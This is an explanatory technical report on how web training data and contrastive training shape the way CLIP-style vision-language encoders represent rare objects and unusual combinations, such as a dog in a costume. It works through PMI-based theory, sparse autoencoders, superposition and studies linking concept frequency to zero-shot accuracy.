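# How training data shapes the way vision-language encoders represent unusual concepts

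## Vision-language encoders, their training data and what a feature is

A vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that convert their inputs into vectors of the same length. Training makes the vectors for an image and its caption similar, and the vectors for mismatched images and captions dissimilar. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Image search, image classification and chatbots that accept photographs all use such encoders.

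The largest standard version of CLIP turns a photograph of a terrier in a pumpkin costume into 768 numbers, called the image's embedding. These numbers carry information about the dog, probably about the costume, and possibly about the combination as a distinct concept. Nobody gave the network a category for costumed dogs. It learned whatever it represents about them from image-caption pairs from the web and a single training rule, so an explanation has to start with those.

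### Contrastive training

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, an older convolutional design and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. The text encoder is a small transformer. Each encoder ends in a linear map into a shared space, where every vector has length one. The dot product of two vectors in this space is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

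Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs yields an N × N table of similarities between images and captions, with N true pairings on the diagonal and N² − N false ones elsewhere. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. The contrastive loss treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question (which of these captions belongs to this image?) and each column as the reverse question. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, give the loss as a formula, which in a more compact notation is

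$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}}}\right],\qquad s_{ik}=\frac{\phi(x_i)\cdot\psi(t_k)}{T}$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder, and x and t are the images and captions, so sᵢₖ is the similarity of image i and caption k divided by T. T is the temperature, which sets how much small differences in similarity count. The first logarithm scores a row of the table and the second scores a column.

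Suppose the pumpkin terrier has similarity 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with the caption of an ordinary dog and 0.20 with the caption of a pumpkin. At T = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the true caption gets a probability of only about 0.58. At T = 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, the same similarities give it more than 0.99. Late in training, a small edge over near-miss captions can therefore give the true caption nearly all the probability.

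Encoding a detail of the picture reduces the loss only if the detail helps to separate the true caption from the others in the batch, however striking it may be to a person. Information about the dog rules out most captions, and information about the costume rules out most of the remaining captions about dogs.

A trained encoder can label images in categories for which it had no dedicated training. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a terrier", embeds all the sentences, and picks the one whose vector lies closest to the image's:

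$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \phi(x)^\top \psi(y'_k)$$

where y′ₖ is the sentence for class k. In this way CLIP labelled 76.2% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. The wording matters. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting the bare class name into a sentence, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different sentences. A bare "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete.

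Much of the evidence about unusual concepts consists of zero-shot scores. For the pumpkin terrier, the score shows only whether the encoder rated the terrier sentence a better match than the other 999. An encoder could choose the right sentence without having a component for costumed dogs, and it could also have such a component and still choose the wrong sentence. Findings about accuracy are therefore at best indirect evidence about internal features, and vice versa.

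### From alt-text to training caption

Most of the captions began as alt-text, the text that a web page's code attaches to an image in case the image cannot load. Screen readers also read it aloud, and search engines use it to index the page. To build the dataset described in *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) took image tags with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, detected the language, downloaded the images, and removed texts under five characters and image files under 5 KB. They used the remaining alt-text as captions without editing it.

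Alt-text often describes its image poorly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that many alt-texts are written to raise a site's visibility in search results. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched their data for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the best match was captioned "sun snow dog". The caption for the pumpkin terrier might be a line about its owner's weekend, or a product name and a size.

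The volunteer organisation LAION added a further step when assembling its datasets. It used an existing CLIP model to score the similarity of each image and its text, and removed pairs with low scores. According to Qu and Xie, the cut-off for LAION-400M, which has 400 million pairs, was a cosine similarity of 0.3. For LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, it was 0.28, and 2.32 billion pairs remained. Across all languages, the filter removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. It would remove an odd picture with an accurate caption if OpenAI's CLIP failed to connect the two, so the datasets inherit the older model's weaknesses. According to *LAION-400M* (2021), LAION published the image addresses, texts and similarity scores, so anyone can count words in the captions.

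Radford and colleagues reported that they gathered the original CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The queries were frequent words from English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, article titles and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary database. OpenAI never released the pairs, so nobody outside the company can inspect them. For that reason, most replications rely on LAION, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes.

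In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild CLIP's data recipe and called the result MetaCLIP. They matched 1.6 billion English alt-texts from Common Crawl against a reconstructed list of 500,000 entries. If an entry had fewer than 20,000 matches, they kept every matching image-text pair. For a more common entry, they selected each matching pair with probability 20,000 divided by the number of matches, and they kept a pair if it was selected for any of its entries. This produced 400 million pairs. A later version used a threshold of 170,000 and has 2.5 billion pairs.

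Capping protects rare words but does little for rare combinations of common words, unless the phrase itself is on the list. If "dog" and "costume" each match two million texts, each word has a 1% chance of selecting a given caption, so a caption containing both is kept about 2% of the time. A caption naming an obscure snake is always kept if the snake's name has fewer than 20,000 matches.

YFCC-15M is much smaller and comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The parent collection has 99.2 million photographs with titles, descriptions and tags, according to *LiT* (2021). Many of the titles are camera file names. Radford and colleagues kept only images with a title or description in natural English, which left 15 million. The dataset is small enough for experiments that retrain an encoder from scratch. However, two versions share the name. *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*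 (2022) found that English words made up 72% of the text in the original version and 92% in a later one, so results from the two are not strictly comparable.

### Encoders in use in 2026

*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes contrastive training on image-text pairs from the web as still the dominant route to general-purpose visual representations. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 image encoders to each of three small language models and compared the resulting systems on 11 benchmarks. The encoders with language supervision were OpenAI's CLIP, MetaCLIP, its multilingual successor MetaCLIP 2, Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2, and the family that *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced. SigLIP 2 and the MetaCLIP models took the top ranks. With one of the language models, OpenAI's 2021 model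 averaged 49.8, not far behind the best SigLIP 2, which averaged 55.0 but also worked at a higher image resolution.

Some newer encoders are trained differently from CLIP. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*) replaces the multiple-choice questions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every cell of the table. It adds a captioning task throughout the main training run and, in the last fifth, a task in which the image encoder sees part of a picture and must match features of the whole. Its training data, WebLI, contains 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, and *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes it as private. Outsiders therefore cannot count what is in the training data of one of the strongest current families, and results from a LAION-trained CLIP apply to it only by analogy. Some recent systems have no separate image encoder. Gemma 4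 12B, for example, feeds patches of pixels straight to the language model (*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026).

### Features and sparse autoencoders

In this report, a feature is a direction in an encoder's internal activations that responds to one recognisable kind of content. Activations are the numbers a layer produces for an image, and the embedding is the last set of them. If a direction stands for dogs, the activations for a picture of a dog extend much further along it than those for a picture of a teapot.

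Features often don't match single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can use far more concepts than it has neurons, but any one image involves only a few of them, so the network can store concepts along overlapping directions with little interference. The final embedding also has a simpler reason. The contrastive loss depends only on dot products between image and text vectors, and these don't change if the same rotation is applied to both sets of vectors. The loss is therefore the same whether "dog" is represented by coordinate 212 or by a blend of all 768 coordinates.

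A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for better directions after the encoder's training is over. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, write its decomposition of an activation vector **x** as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{SAE}}} a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

The vectors **v**ᵢ are the dictionary, a fixed list of learned directions. Each activation aᵢ(**x**) measures how strongly direction **v**ᵢ is present in this image, **b** is a constant, and **ε** is the part the sum does not reproduce. Training makes **ε** small while forcing nearly all of the aᵢ to zero. Dreyer and colleagues used a dictionary of 30,000 directions and kept only the 64 largest activations for each image. To learn what a direction stands for, they collected the images that activate it most.

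The remainder **ε** is not negligible. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) replaced one CLIP model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions of them, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. The paper's alternative builds sparsity into the encoder by widening the embedding to 55,296 numbers and forbidding negative values. Under 1% of those numbers were active for a typical image, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary CLIP's.

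For the pumpkin terrier, an SAE might produce separate dog and costume features, both active, or a compound feature that responds to a dog in a costume and only weakly to either part alone. These results imply different things about the encoder, and the SAE's output does not show which is correct. A compound feature can appear even if the encoder simply adds a dog direction and a costume direction. If those directions are perpendicular and of length one, the projection onto the direction halfway between them is 1.41 for a costumed dog and 0.71 for a bare dog or an empty costume. With a threshold of 1, only the costumed dog activates the feature, which then looks like a pure detector of costumed dogs. SAEs do apply such thresholds. The limit of 64 active directions also favors the compound feature, because it uses one direction instead of two.

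The directions an SAE finds also depend on the images used to fit it, the inspection set. Dreyer and colleagues used ImageNet, where more than a hundred of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, a very different mix from the web pairs used to train the encoder. A fine-grained dog feature in such a dictionary might partly reflect both the encoder's training data and the inspection set.

### What "atypical" can mean

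Night snakes are rare and few captions name them, so counting how often the name appears gives a fair idea of how little an encoder had to learn from. A dog in a costume is a rare combination of two common things, so counting either word would miss what is unusual. The relevant measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how often the two occur together compared with chance.

A familiar object can also appear in a rare pose or setting, such as a chair lying on its side or a cow on a beach. Captions are a weak guide to these cases, because someone who writes "chair" may not mention that it has fallen over. An ordinary subject can also appear in a rare style, such as a dog in stained glass or crochet. Stuffed animals are hard to categorize, because a plush dog is a dog in an unusual material but also a toy, and toys are among the most common products on the web.

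Something unusual in the world may be common in the training data. Dogs rarely wear costumes, but people tend to photograph them when they do, and shops that sell dog costumes post pictures of dogs wearing them. A dog sleeping on a rug may never appear online. Data selection then shifts the proportions again, by capping the number of examples for common words or by discarding image-text pairs that an older model scored low. An encoder could therefore have trained on many images of costumed dogs, in which case a feature for them would be unsurprising. Checking this requires counting those images in the training data.

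## Why contrastive training could produce features for rare combinations

The contrastive loss depends only on the similarities between images and captions. Theory describes quite precisely which similarities minimise the loss, but it is less precise about the internal directions that produce them. The case for a costumed-dog feature depends on those directions.

### The score that training aims for

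Take one row of the table, with one image and N captions. One caption belongs to the image, and the others are random draws from the dataset. A caption that is common everywhere is likely to turn up among the random draws, so its mere presence is weak evidence of a match. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption t is the true one for image x is proportional to p(t | x)/p(t), which measures how much more probable the caption is with this image than in general. The loss exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, so the ideal score is the logarithm of this ratio. The columns lead to the same ratio, and the ideal score is

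$$s^*(x,t)=\ln\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}$$

This is the PMI between the image and the caption. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result for CLIP's loss in the limit of very large batches. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same optimum for a loss made of yes-or-no decisions, so something similar should hold for SigLIP 2. Before CLIP, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, approximates a table of PMI values between words and their neighbours, as *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) recounts.

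An encoder can only approximate the ideal table. A table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. Uesaka and colleagues point out that scores computed from vectors of d numbers form a table of rank at most d + 1, where the extra 1 comes from the constant. CLIP's vectors have 768 numbers, so its limit is 769, while the ideal table for a single batch could have a rank of up to 32,768.

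It is unclear how much this limit on rank hurts in practice. Uesaka and colleagues replaced each vector with a weighted set of vectors and used a more flexible similarity measure. When they trained on 3 million captioned images and fitted linear classifiers to the embeddings, their best variant averaged 69.0% across 13 benchmarks, against 67.0% for an ordinary CLIP. However, a variant that kept the dot product, and therefore the limit on rank, did as well as the flexible one in zero-shot classification (27.3% against 27.0%).

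### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 captions with the following invented counts.

| Words | Captions with each word | Joint captions expected by chance | Actual joint captions | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, costume | 20,000 and 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | ln 10 = 2.3 |
| dog, welding | 20,000 and 500 | 10 | 1 | ln 0.1 = −2.3 |

Only one caption in a thousand mentions both a dog and a costume, but that is ten times as many as expected by chance, so the pair is strongly associated despite being rare. Dogs and welding, however, appear together a tenth as often as expected by chance.

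These PMI values are between words, but the training target is the PMI between an image and a whole caption. The two are easy to connect if every caption names the dog and the costume whenever the picture shows them. The PMI between a picture of a dog and a caption that says "dog" is then ln(0.02 / (0.02 × 0.02)) = ln 50 ≈ 3.9.

The same counts give a rough estimate of how much each distinction lowers the training loss. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, about 655 images show dogs and 33 show costumed dogs. An encoder that detects nothing assigns equal probability to every caption, so its loss is ln 32,768 = 10.4 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Detecting the dog narrows the choice to 655 captions and lowers the loss by ln 50 = 3.9 nats. Detecting the costume as well narrows it to 33 and lowers the loss by another ln 20 = 3.0 nats.

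For a single picture of a costumed dog, recognizing the costume reduces the loss almost as much as recognizing the dog, but averaged over the batch, the reduction is far smaller. Telling dogs from everything else reduces the loss by 3.9 nats on 2% of pairs, an average of 0.078 nats per pair. Telling costumed dogs from other dogs reduces it by 3.0 nats on 0.1% of pairs, an average of 0.003. Recognizing a snake named in 20 of the million captions would reduce the loss by about 10 nats when the snake appeared, but by only 0.0002 on average.

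Larger batches also give more weight to fine distinctions, because they contain more similar examples. In a batch of 256, a costumed dog would compete with about five other dogs, so once the encoder had detected the dog, detecting the costume could reduce the loss by at most ln 6 ≈ 1.8 nats.

A general costume direction would separate costumed dogs from other dogs as well as a compound feature would, and it would also help with the 4,000 examples of costumes without dogs. It would reduce the average loss by ln 200 × 0.5%, or 0.026 nats, about nine times the reduction from costumed dogs alone. To be useful, a compound feature has to add something that the dog and costume directions don't provide together.

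### When separate directions are enough

Suppose the encoder has one direction for dogs and one for costumes, and each contributes the score that would be ideal for it alone. A costumed dog and its caption then score ln 50 + ln 200 = 3.9 + 5.3 = 9.2. Costumed dogs make up one pair in a thousand, so their ideal score is ln 1,000 = 6.9. The sum is too high by 2.3, which is the PMI of "dog" and "costume". For the welding dog, the sum is 3.9 + 7.6 = 11.5 and the ideal is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, so the sum is too low by 2.3. A compound feature could correct the score in either case.

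This toy calculation assumes that captions always name both things, and it ignores the scores of mismatched pairs. Including those scores weakens the case for a compound feature. Suppose the dog direction is positive for pictures and captions with a dog and negative for those without, and the costume direction works the same way. After scaling to length one, a costumed dog has similarity 1 with captions that name both, 0 with captions that name only one, and −1 with captions that name neither. At CLIP's lowest temperature, a difference of 1 in similarity amounts to 100 nats. These two directions alone therefore sort all the pictures almost perfectly, and scoring a correct match too highly does no harm.

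Real captions are less reliable, and then the errors can matter. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, worked out what happens when one adds up word vectors to represent several words at once. With captions in place of neighbouring words, their result for a costumed dog and a caption t becomes

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{both},t)=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{dog},t)+\mathrm{PMI}(\text{costume},t)+\sigma_t-\tau$$

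$$\tau=\ln\frac{p(\text{dog},\text{costume})}{p(\text{dog})\,p(\text{costume})},\qquad \sigma_t=\ln\frac{p(\text{dog},\text{costume}\mid t)}{p(\text{dog}\mid t)\,p(\text{costume}\mid t)}$$

The gap of 2.3 in the example is τ, and σ is zero there because the caption makes clear whether both things are in the picture. τ is the same for every caption of a given image, so it cancels out when the loss compares captions for one image, but not when it compares images for one caption. In the latter case, the sum overrates every image of a costumed dog by a factor of ten. To correct this, the encoder would have to lower the scores of all those images, which would require detecting the combination in some form.

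The better argument for a compound feature comes from σ, which varies from caption to caption. Suppose the word "parade" is as common in captions of ordinary dogs as in captions generally, 2.5 times as common with costumes without dogs, and 40 times as common with costumed dogs. Directions fitted to ordinary dogs and to costumes without dogs would add up to ln 1 + ln 2.5 = 0.9, but the ideal score for a costumed dog is ln 40 = 3.7. The encoder could increase the costume direction's contribution, but then "parade" would score too high for costumes without dogs. A feature for costumed dogs could raise the score for them alone. So the benefit of a compound feature depends less on how often two things occur together than on whether people write something about the combination that they would not write about either part.

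*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) gives the matching condition for vision-language models. A set of embeddings splits exactly into a sum of one vector per factor, such as animal and outfit, if and only if the factors are conditionally independent under the model's probabilities. In the paper's experiments, such sums often approximated the embeddings of composite concepts well enough for simple classification and retrieval methods.

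With sums, an encoder also needs only 200 directions to represent every combination of a hundred animals and a hundred outfits, whereas a separate direction for each combination would take 10,000. An encoder with limited capacity would benefit from using sums where they are accurate and keeping compound features for combinations where sums produce large errors.

Still, an encoder can have additive structure without having learned it. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) notes that randomly initialised text encoders already have roughly additive embeddings when each factor corresponds to its own piece of the text. In one of its examples, training destroyed this structure.

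### Which directions survive the limit on size

The rank limit forces an encoder to drop something, and work on matrix factorisation describes what it should keep. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen et al., 2021) studies encoders trained on images alone, where a matching pair is two altered copies of one picture, such as two crops. It treats the altered copies as a network, linking two copies whenever both could come from the same original picture. A chain of intermediate bulldogs might connect two very different French bulldogs, while links between dogs and cats would be very rare. With a slightly modified loss, the best encoder with k dimensions recovers the k leading eigenvectors of this network, up to a linear transformation. These eigenvectors pick out the network's most self-contained groups, so the encoder needs more dimensions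 when there are more such groups.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, extended the argument to images and captions. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\big[f(x)\cdot g(t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[(f(x)\cdot g(t))^2\big]$$

where f and g are the image and text encoders. The first term raises the scores of true pairs, as CLIP's loss does, but the second penalises random pairs by the square of their score. Completing the square turns this loss, up to a constant, into the error of a factorisation. The two encoders together approximate a table with the entries

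$$\tilde{P}(x,t)=\frac{p(x,t)}{\sqrt{p(x)\,p(t)}}$$

Each singular direction of the table pairs a pattern across images with a pattern across captions. Its singular value, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two patterns are associated. If the networks can represent any function, the best solution keeps the k directions with the largest singular values, up to rotation and rescaling.

In this theory, whether captions mention a dog's costume matters much more than how often dogs wear one. If the captions of costumed dogs always mention the costume, and no other image's caption describes a costumed dog, the group is closed, and a closed group has a singular value of 1 however small it is. If only half of the costumed dogs have captions that mention the costume, and the rest have captions like those of ordinary dogs, the singular value for telling the two kinds of dog apart falls to 0.70.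 If one caption in ten mentions the costume, it falls to 0.31. Making costumed dogs ten times rarer changes these values by less than 0.01.

CLIP's loss rewards features for rare groups less than the altered loss does. Under the altered loss, a closed group's score can rise to one divided by its share of the data, which is 1,000 for costumed dogs and about 53 for other dogs, so the larger score exactly offsets the rarity. CLIP's vectors all have length one and its loss uses logarithms, which is why detecting dogs was worth 26 times as much as picking out the costumed ones in the earlier calculation. The factorisation results are a good guide to the importance of captions but probably overstate how well CLIP represents rare groups.

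They also describe only the best final solution, not the order in which the encoder learns distinctions during training. Each training step is based on the loss on one batch, so the encoder should generally first learn the distinctions that reduce the loss most on average. A direction for dogs should therefore appear well before anything specific to costumed dogs. This order is inferred from the size of those reductions, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not cover it.

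Ordinary factorisation also doesn't determine what any single direction represents, because its solutions can be rotated freely, just as with CLIP's loss. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed most of this freedom by forbidding negative values. They assumed that the data consist of hidden classes and that each matching pair is drawn at random from within one class. If there are as many dimensions as classes, one optimal solution gives each class its own dimension. If every class also has at least one example that belongs to no other class, this is the only optimal solution, apart from reordering or rescaling the dimensions.

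The toy dataset has four classes: costumed dogs, other dogs, costumes without dogs, and everything else. "Dog" would not qualify as a class because images of costumed dogs always go with costume captions, so images and captions aren't paired at random among the dogs. Non-negative training would give costumed dogs their own dimension, and no dimension would represent dogs in general. This is the clearest theoretical route to a compound feature, but it needs a dimension for every class and a constraint that standard CLIP doesn't have. Qin and colleagues cite these results in support of their sparse version of CLIP, which has the constraint and many more dimensions.

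Wang and colleagues sketched the extension to images and captions but ran their experiments only on images. About 90% of the dimensions were zero for any one image. When they kept only the 512 most active of 2,048 dimensions, accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet stayed at 68.9%. The dimensions they dropped would include any for rare combinations, so an encoder could gain or lose such features without changing its score on a standard benchmark.

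### Sharing dimensions

So far the argument has treated 768 dimensions as room for about 768 directions. Superposition relaxes this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features **x** into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

The matrix W assigns each feature a direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always active, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

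Rare features can share a dimension with little interference because they are seldom active at the same time. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one produces a negative value for the other, which ReLU removes. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel out. If "dog" and "welding" shared a dimension in this way, the encoder would fail on only one of the 20,499 pictures that contain either, the picture of a welding dog.

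Superposition therefore makes room for a costumed-dog feature that would never get a dimension of its own. But it can also make rare combinations harder to represent, since overlapping two features adds the least error when they almost never occur together. The rarest features may still not be represented. In another experiment with five features in two dimensions, making one of them about 2.5 times rarer than the others was enough for the best solution to drop it.

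Elhage and colleagues found that networks gave features that tend to occur together perpendicular directions when there was room and placed them side by side when there was less. When there was less still, the networks merged the two features into one direction that represented their sum. Such a merged direction resembles a compound feature. However, the merged features in that experiment were always active together, and all the pairs merged only when the features were active in at least a quarter of inputs. "Dog" and "costume" are far from meeting either condition. Despite their high PMI, their ordinary correlation is only 0.09, because 95% of the dogs wear no costume. Merging would be more plausible for things that almost always appear together, such as a bride and a wedding dress.

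In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) later found that overlap can be useful. They trained similar networks on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. Related words ended up in clusters, and the months formed a circle. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so detecting one helped the network to reconstruct the other. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when the training penalised large weights. The penalty favours shared patterns because using them requires total squared weights roughly equal to the number of dimensions, while storing each word separately requires a total roughly equal to the number of words.

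If image encoders behave similarly, their directions for dogs and costumes would partly align. A costume would then slightly strengthen the encoder's signal for a dog, even without a feature specific to costumed dogs. However, the networks of Prieto and colleagues were not trained on images, and they learned to reconstruct their input rather than to match images with text.

### What theory leaves open about real encoders

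These results rest on assumptions that don't closely match practice. According to *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025), most theory on contrastive training with several kinds of data assumes that a few shared hidden variables generate the data and that the encoders are linear, and neither assumption is close to how people use CLIP. The factorisation results assume the networks can represent any function, which avoids the linear assumption but doesn't account for what a Vision Transformer can easily learn. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy models that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

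Accuracy data can't easily distinguish between the explanations either. Qu and Xie found that CLIP recognises objects less accurately in pairs with a low word PMI. Encoders would show this pattern if they had compound features only for familiar pairs, but also if they had no compound features and stored unrelated things in opposite directions, so that the representations of a dog and a welding torch partly cancelled each other out.

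Two encoders that produce the same table of similarities have the same loss, however they compute those similarities. One could detect costumed dogs in an early layer and pass that signal on, while the other could add a dog direction to a costume direction at the end.

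## How often concepts occur in training data, and how well encoders recognise them

Encoders should recognise common concepts better than rare ones, because detecting dogs lowers an encoder's average loss far more than detecting a snake named in only 20 of every million captions. In 2024 two research groups tested this by counting how often concepts occur in public training sets and comparing the counts with zero-shot accuracy. Both found that encoders were more accurate on more common concepts. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from frequency itself, partly because counting a concept in 400 million captioned pictures is hard.

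### Counting a concept

Searching the captions takes the least computation of the methods for counting how often a concept occurs. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Most were class names or nouns from test captions, and a few were activities such as brushing teeth. They reduced the words in each training caption to their dictionary forms and indexed the captions by word. For a name of several words, they kept the captions that contain all of them in any order, so "snake in our garden last night" counts as a match for "night snake".

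Captions also refer to the same concept by different names, and some of those names have other meanings. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) used language models to handle both problems. They asked ChatGPT for the common names for each concept and searched for every caption containing any of them. They then used Llama 2 to filter out captions that used a name in another sense, such as those about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods when the concept was the tiger. For each concept, they adjusted the definition until more than 85% of a small sample of the remaining captions were correct. They could not measure how many relevant captions the method missed, because nobody has labelled the whole dataset.

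Searching captions misses anything in a picture that its caption doesn't mention, so Udandarao and colleagues also ran RAM++, an image-tagging model, on the pictures. They gave it a short description of each concept and accepted only tags with a score of at least 0.7, because lower thresholds let in more false tags. Their main count, the overlap, is the number of image-caption pairs in which the caption names the concept and RAM++ detects it in the picture. If the pumpkin terrier's caption mentions only its owner's weekend, the picture isn't counted for terriers, or even for dogs.

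Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, found RAM++'s confidence scores unreliable across a very large vocabulary, so they added a second model that has to locate each tagged concept in the picture. They used this method to label 128 million pairs with 12,253 concepts. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, measured concept frequency without naming the concepts. They fitted an SAE to an encoder trained on images alone and summed how strongly each SAE direction responds across a dataset. This can count textures and backgrounds that no caption mentions, but only if the SAE has a direction for them.

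### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the results of 10 CLIP models, trained on four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, and 24 text-to-image models trained on a fifth dataset. For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}(n)\approx a+b\,\log_{10}n$$

Here n is the number of matching pairs, and b is the gain in percentage points from having ten times as many pairs. The trend held for several wordings of the prompt, for image search as well as classification, and for counts from captions alone or images alone. It was weaker in the text-to-image models.

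The table gives the average accuracy (%) of a mid-sized image encoder (ViT-B/16) trained on each of the four datasets. The columns group concepts by number of matching pairs.

| Training set | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
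| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

With LAION-400M, accuracy rises from 52.1% to 70.7% over three tenfold increases in the number of pairs, or about 6.2 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the number of pairs goes with a gain of 1.9 points, and a gain of 10 points takes about 41 times as many pairs. A concept with 100 pairs would need about 4,100 to gain 10 points and nearly 170,000 to gain 20. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that linear improvement requires exponentially more data. They also argue that CLIP's results are not strictly "zero-shot", since its training data already contain so many of the tested concepts.

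This calculation uses differences between concepts to predict how accuracy on a single concept would change with more pictures, and that prediction may be wrong. Adding 4,000 pictures of an obscure bird could raise the encoder's accuracy on that bird by much more than 10 points, or by less.

The rows of the table also differ far more than a simple reading of the formula would suggest. Concepts with 1 to 10 matching pairs reach 12% in CC-3M and 52% in LAION-400M, even though concepts this rare in the much larger dataset are presumably more obscure. The other pairs in the dataset must therefore matter a great deal. An encoder that has learned to distinguish hundreds of kinds of bird probably needs few examples to learn another. The paper's subtitle therefore overstates the effect of concept frequency by claiming that it "determines" performance.

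Surprisingly, the concepts in the first column, which have no matching pairs, do about as well with LAION-400M as those with 1 to 10 pairs, and slightly better in the largest LAION-400M model (60.4% against 58.9%). Some of this may be real generalisation from related concepts and informative names. But the procedure also finds no red-necked grebes in LAION-400M, and it seems unlikely that 400 million web images include no captioned picture of a widespread water bird, so many of the zeros are probably misses. Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with zero matches out of their main plots for this reason, and found that the trend held when they included them.

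### Near-copies, synthetic data and mismatched captions

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises with a concept's frequency only because common concepts have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. From a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with 200 million image-text pairs, they removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. A CLIP model trained on the rest was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of frequency.

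They also tested a model trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and found the same trend. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of web data, but doesn't rule this out. Image generators often draw rare concepts wrongly, as the same paper found for Stable Diffusion, so synthetic images of concepts that are rare on the web may also be poor.

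Comparing web datasets does little to separate the effect of frequency from other causes, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them. Concept counts in the four CLIP datasets correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, although the datasets differ greatly in size and filtering. LAION counts can therefore roughly stand in for counts from private data. Parashar and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP also follows LAION counts. But a snake that is rare in one dataset is rare in nearly all of them, so its rarity is hard to separate from anything else that makes it difficult to recognise.

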